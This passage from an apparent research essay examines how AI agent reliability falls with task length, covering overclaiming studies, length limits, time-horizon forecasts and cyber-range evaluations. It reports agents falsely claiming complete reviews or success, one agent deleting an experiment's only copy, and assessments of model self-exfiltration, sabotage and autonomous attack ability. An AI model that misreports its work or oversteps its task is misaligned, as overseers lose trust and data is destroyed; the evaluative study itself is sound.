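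A reporting rate of 20% is realistic for some work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of proofs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although all the files fitted in its context window. The agent disclosed this in only 19.6% of those incomplete reviews. In the rest, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

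Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the five scenarios demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

Long runs make unreported failures harder to find. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs, and the models did worse as runs got longer. A small model trained for this task did better, so the weakness may be fixable.

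Some runs passed their tests but also did damage. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved, so a success rate based on final results would not reflect the damage.

Short tasks need checking too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that operate simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success, and these claims were more common on easier tasks. But a person can check a two-minute task at a glance, while checking a day's work may take hours.

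A good check can greatly lower the success rate needed to justify delegation. If checking takes a share q of the time it would take to do the work, and catches every failure before it does harm, delegation is worthwhile whenever S is greater than q. If checking takes a fifth of the time, the break-even rate is 20% even for the database change, and with constant hazard the company could delegate tasks of up to 5.3 hours instead of two minutes. Checkpoints during a task help for the same reason.

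### Refusals in long contexts

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they mostly test this with short prompts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added long filler text to requests that agents should refuse. As the filler grew, one model refused much more often and another much less. The agents also became worse at harmless tasks, so some of the extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution. The study covered only four models, all from 2025, and filler isn't the same as the history of a real task. Still, an operator can't assume that a refusal rate measured on short prompts will hold late in a long run.

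### Choosing a length limit by testing

An operator who wants to set a maximum task length can find one in five steps:

1. **Test beyond the intended length.** For one-hour tasks, that means testing at 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours. The extra lengths reveal a cliff just past the intended limit, and the doublings allow the squaring check.
2. **Use many tasks and repeat each one.** Some of the repeats should reword the request. Reviewers should read a sample of the full records, because the agent's own report is not good evidence of what it did.
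3. **Look for a breaking point.** If success drops much faster than the squaring check predicts, the operator should test more lengths around the drop and find out what grows there, such as the amount of text or the number of things to track.
4. **Set the limit with a margin.** The right margin depends on the shape of the curve.
5. **Retest after every change.** A new model, scaffold or reasoning setting can move the breaking point. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting at regular intervals, since the databases and tools around an agent change even when the agent doesn't.

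To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, an operator needs to see 29 successes in a row. The same confidence in a 99% success rate requires 299, which takes a long time when each task lasts hours. In high-stakes work, it will often be easier to add a check, which lowers the break-even rate, than to prove that the agent doesn't need one.

Those runs should also cover different tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Because most tasks always had the same outcome, the agent's total barely changed between two sessions of 512 runs, from 103 successes to 97. That stability is little evidence of how it would do on other tasks. From the study's figures, the standard error of its estimated success rate on new tasks of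 the same kind would be about 3.5 percentage points with one run of each task and 2.9 points with eight. Using the same 1,024 runs on 1,024 different tasks would reduce it to 1.2 points.

On the imaginary cliff, a limit at half the 50% horizon leaves a wide margin. If an update shortened that horizon by a quarter without anyone noticing, the agent would still succeed on 98.8% of tasks at the limit. A smooth curve has no such safe region. Under constant hazard, lowering the limit from the 50% horizon to half of it raises success only from 50% to 71%. In that case, the operator should read the limit off the curve at the break-even success rate, using the lower end of the uncertainty interval.

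### The case against fixed length limits

A fixed limit on length is simple to enforce and can help before anyone understands the cause of a failure, though length is often a poor guide to risk. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after users found that it became hostile and erratic in long ones.

In some fields, task length barely predicts success. METR sets aside a benchmark when success falls too slowly as tasks get longer. At METR's cutoff, an agent that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks would still fail on 27% of one-hour tasks, so even a strict limit on task length would leave it unreliable. The kind of work can matter more than its length. For example, OpenAI researchers' agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models.

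People can also get around a limit on task length by splitting a long job into permitted pieces. Under constant hazard, if nobody checks the pieces, the job is no more likely to succeed than if it were done in one piece. If reliability depends mainly on how many things the agent must track, a short task in a large project may be riskier than a long task in a small one.

Time horizons are also easy to misapply because they are measured by how long tasks take people. METR notes that successful agents usually work several times faster than people, so a two-hour time limit on an agent would allow tasks much longer than a two-hour horizon.

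Limiting task length doesn't prevent harmful actions that take a single step. An agent can delete a database as quickly in a two-minute task as in a two-day one. Restricting what the agent may do without approval addresses that risk directly and doesn't require knowing how its success rate changes with task length.

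## What does it mean for forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Breaking into a company's network is a long task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, estimates in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a complete operation takes experts weeks or months. If a model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, the length of the tasks it can complete limits the harm it can do.

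Risk assessors can argue that if a harm requires a task of a certain length, and a model nearly always fails at much shorter tasks, then the model is very unlikely to cause that harm by itself. If the model's time horizon grows at a known rate, they can also estimate roughly when this argument will stop working.

The argument applies only to harms that require completing a long task. It also assumes that the model works alone, without an expert to take over the hard parts.

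### How evaluators use length to rule out risks

In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself out of human control or sabotaging its developer, partly because its 50% horizon was only about two hours. METR (2025) then assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it, and planned to review whole companies using both capability tests and extrapolation.

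OpenAI's thresholds use task length less directly. A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This requires it to sustain a whole operation. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, but after preliminary tests of its next model, Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level.

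For AI research, Google could still conclude that Gemini 4 Argon had not significantly sped up the work from end to end. Anthropic would find this harder to argue. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, quotes Anthropic as saying it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. That threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

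### The trend and its extrapolation

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. A naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. Working backwards from that point puts the trend line at about 43 hours in November 2026. The table starts from those 43 hours and varies only the doubling time.

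| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in July 2027 | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52-fold | 600 hours | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 200 hours | July 2028 |
| 4.9 months | 5-fold | 133 hours | February 2029 |

Mistakes in the horizons themselves would matter less. Errors in METR's human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast dates by about four months. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested bias is that METR may have hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks are longer than they appear, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

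The bigger weakness is that the extrapolation runs far past METR's longest tasks. Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for shorter tasks, so nobody knows how much models must improve to get from 20-hour tasks to 200-hour ones.

Tests of cyber skills show a similar pace. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the 80% horizon on short, self-contained cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five sets of tasks, from commands that take under a minute to challenges that take many hours, and found a doubling time of about five months.

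Two models then far exceeded AISI's trend. The six longest tasks take experts 8 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time with the limit in place. AISI points out that its tasks are too short to show how sharply these models' reliability would fall on longer ones. The results would look the same whether reliability dropped suddenly at 15 hours or declined gradually out to 100.

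### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. The forecast's 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours.

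In less than two months, the forecast looked too low. METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded in March that the January figures were much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

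METR's trend line implies a horizon of roughly 50 to 65 hours at the end of December, which is above the January range but well below the March guess. The January median was four or five months behind the trend, and the March guess was about three months ahead of it. The comparison is rough because it uses a point on a trend line rather than a measurement of any model.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. An error of a few months is small for a quantity that grows tenfold in a year, but it could still leave a developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards caught unprepared.

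### Could length grow faster than exponentially?

When a model already gets nearly every step right, a small gain in accuracy lets it complete much longer tasks. The table shows how many steps a model can complete with 50% success as its per-step reliability rises by two percentage points at a time.

| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 92% | 8 |
| 94% | 11 |
| 96% | 17 |
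| 98% | 34 |
| 100% | No limit |

If reliability rose by two points every six months, the length of tasks a model can complete would grow faster and faster and become unlimited within two and a half years. This hyperbolic growth is one argument for forecasts in which task length grows faster than exponentially. But the argument assumes that developers remove the last errors as quickly as the earlier ones. If they instead halve the error rate every six months, task length doubles every six months, which is exponential growth.

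METR compared the two patterns on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Growth has sped up since. Greenblatt gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest estimate is about 110 days, but its interval extends to 149 days, so progress may have been no faster in 2026 than in 2025.

At least one faster-than-exponential forecast has already proved too high. A commenter on tdo's post read the corresponding line in *AI 2027* as an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes in February 2026, about two doublings lower.

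Horizons could also grow faster because long projects are easier to divide. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can share a month-long project and nearly always a year-long one. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might split a larger project into pieces for others to do, so its total length would hardly matter. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

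Faster AI research could have the same effect. If progress ran at twice its present speed, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8. But METR's trend may already include some of that acceleration, so a forecaster who adds all of it to the trend could count some of it twice.

### Why a test can show no successes until late

Suppose evaluators are worried about an operation of a certain length and build one test of that length. The model's 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows the model's success rate on the test before and after its horizon reaches that length, under constant hazard, a logistic curve with METR's average slope, or a cliff (a Weibull curve with k = 10).

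| Time relative to the horizon reaching the test's length | Constant hazard | Logistic | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 months before | 0.4% | 14% | 0% |
| 7.2 months before | 6% | 23% | 0% |
| 3.6 months before | 25% | 35% | 0% |
| At that point | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.6 months after | 71% | 65% | 99.9% |

On the logistic curve, evaluators would see some successes almost a year ahead. Under constant hazard, there would be about a 50% chance that ten attempts made 7.2 months ahead would all fail. With a cliff, evaluators would get no warning until the last few months, and then the model would go from always failing to almost always succeeding within two doublings.

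An evaluator who has seen only failures therefore can't tell how far away the first success is. The model improves just as steadily in all three columns, so the jump in the last one comes from measuring at a single length and isn't evidence of sudden progress in AI.

### Results on the cyber ranges

The best direct evidence on long attacks comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

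| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluation can therefore go out of date even before a developer announces a new model.

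If each of the 32 steps carried the same risk of failure (a constant hazard) and any failure ended the run, a model that finished 30% of its runs would complete 18 steps on average. The first Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that its failures came somewhat late, but with ten runs the difference could easily be chance.

The runs don't fit that calculation well, because more computing power lets a model recover and keep going. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and AISI expects they would have gone further with a higher limit. Recent models benefit most from higher limits, so a low fixed limit understates their abilities more than those of older models and makes the trend look slower than it is.

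AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

On a broader set of tests, the same change of model looks much less abrupt. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If all the scenarios were equally long and the hazard constant, the half-life would be about 2.5 times as long for Astra as for Sol. An improvement of that size can't turn constant failure into constant success, because a model that solves a range 90% of the time after the improvement would already have solved it 77%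 of the time before.

So either Zero Energy has a cliff, or GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do some necessary part of it. The second explanation seems more likely. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the successful models did original security research during their runs, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. That would be a new ability more than greater endurance, and a forecast based only on task length would have missed it.

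### Rare successes and retries

An attacker who can retry, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success, whereas a company that delegates work needs an agent to succeed nearly every time. The first Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, which gives a 92% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) but a zero chance that all five do (pass^5).

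The 50% horizon is therefore the wrong limit for a forecaster to use. An attacker can complete longer tasks, and the shape of the curve determines how much longer. The table shows how long a task must be, as a multiple of the 50% horizon, before success becomes rare. Of the curves in the table, only the Weibull and logistic match GPT-5's two horizons.

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.67 | Logistic | Cliff |
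|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 | 17 | 290 | 1.2 |

Someone who can afford ten attempts could complete tasks 3.3 times as long as the 50% horizon under constant hazard, and 6 times as long on the Weibull curve. A gradual decline, which looks reassuring to nobody who wants reliable work, is also the more dangerous shape here. With a cliff, retries add almost nothing. (The logistic figure of 290 shows mainly that nobody should trust these curves so far from the data.)

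Retries are cheap. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, and an attacker could run them at the same time.

A second attempt may not have to start from the beginning. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on the same system. Such progress works like the checkpoints developers use in ordinary work.

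The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. But agents' failures cluster on particular tasks, so a 10% success rate may mean that the agent always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the others. Someone set on one particular target would then gain little from retries. A criminal willing to take money from any company could instead try ten different companies, with as good a chance of success as the calculation gives for ten attempts on one.

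### Defenders and messier work

The strongest objection to these forecasts is that real targets defend themselves actively. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre's view in March 2026 that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

An agent attacking a defended network can fail by being caught as well as by making a mistake. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours, so it completes a 20-hour operation 71% of the time on an undefended network. If the operation takes the agent 20 hours and defenders would catch half of all intrusions within eight, its chance of completing the operation undetected falls to 12.5%. Detection reduces the success rate of longer operations most, because each extra hour gives defenders another chance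 to catch the agent.

However, agents usually work faster than people, which gives defenders less time to detect them. If the agent needs a third of the human time, it finishes the same operation in under seven hours and its chance of success rises to 40%. Even at 12.5%, an attacker who tried ten equally protected companies would have a 74% chance of getting into at least one. Detection therefore protects a single target better than a whole economy, unless defenders share what they learn from failed attacks.

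Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and turned off one of the network's protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. The result shows that models can complete a long attack on a fairly well-protected network, but not how often they would succeed against a company whose security staff were watching.

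The security company Irregular reports that a swarm of autonomous agents recently carried out a complete intrusion outside the laboratory, lasting several days and crossing several security boundaries. One case shows that this is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

Another objection is that benchmark trends may not carry over to real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google also supports this objection. METR notes that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

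Based on OpenAI's internal success rates, the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold between March and October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate it would reach 200 hours in the middle of 2029, roughly two years later than on METR's trend. The difference comes mostly from OpenAI's lower starting point.

Automating AI research requires judgement about what to try and whether the results mean anything, so it resembles the messy work that agents do badly. A cyberattack has a clear goal and gives constant feedback, so it is more like a benchmark task. The internal figures are therefore better evidence against forecasts of early automated research than against forecasts of early autonomous cyberattacks.

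### What evaluators can do

Scoring partial progress can give warning before a model completes a full task. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten runs, but ten failures alone are weak evidence that it couldn't, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. It completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. If every step were equally risky, that average would correspond to a 22% chance of finishing. This calculation is crude, but it suggests the model was close to succeeding, and the next leading model finished in three runs out of ten.

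Partial scores are misleading when one step is much harder than the rest. The first Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test didn't measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. Evaluators can also start some runs past such an obstacle, then multiply the success rates of the stages to estimate the success rate for the whole attack. This estimate is probably too high, because models often do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task.

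Tests of single skills have the same limitation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* observes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them in sequence or recover from their own errors. If anything, testing only the individual tasks should therefore overestimate what a model can do in a full attack, unless the model has also learned to correct its errors. *CyScenarioBench* instead concludes that such testing underestimates the risk.

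Evaluators should also test several lengths, preferably by adding or removing stages of the same attack. A rising success rate on the half-length version gives early warning even if the full version has a cliff. For the cliff in the earlier table, the half-length test reaches 50% one doubling, or 3.6 months, before the full test. Evaluators should report the token and attempt budget for each result, because a model that fails at $10 may succeed at $500.

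A developer can use these figures to choose the 50% horizon at which to start preparing. Suppose a 500-hour operation is dangerous, safeguards take six months to build, and a 10% success rate is enough to cause harm. At METR's rate, the horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months. On the Weibull curve, a model has a 10% chance of success on tasks 6 times as long as its 50% horizon, so preparations should begin when that horizon is 500 / (3.2 × 6), or 26 hours. They should begin at 47 hours under constant hazard and at about 140 hours with a cliff.

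METR's trend line was at about 43 hours in November 2026, past the first of these levels and close to the second. OpenAI's internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is far below all three. For this decision, choosing the tasks that best represent the danger matters even more than choosing the curve.
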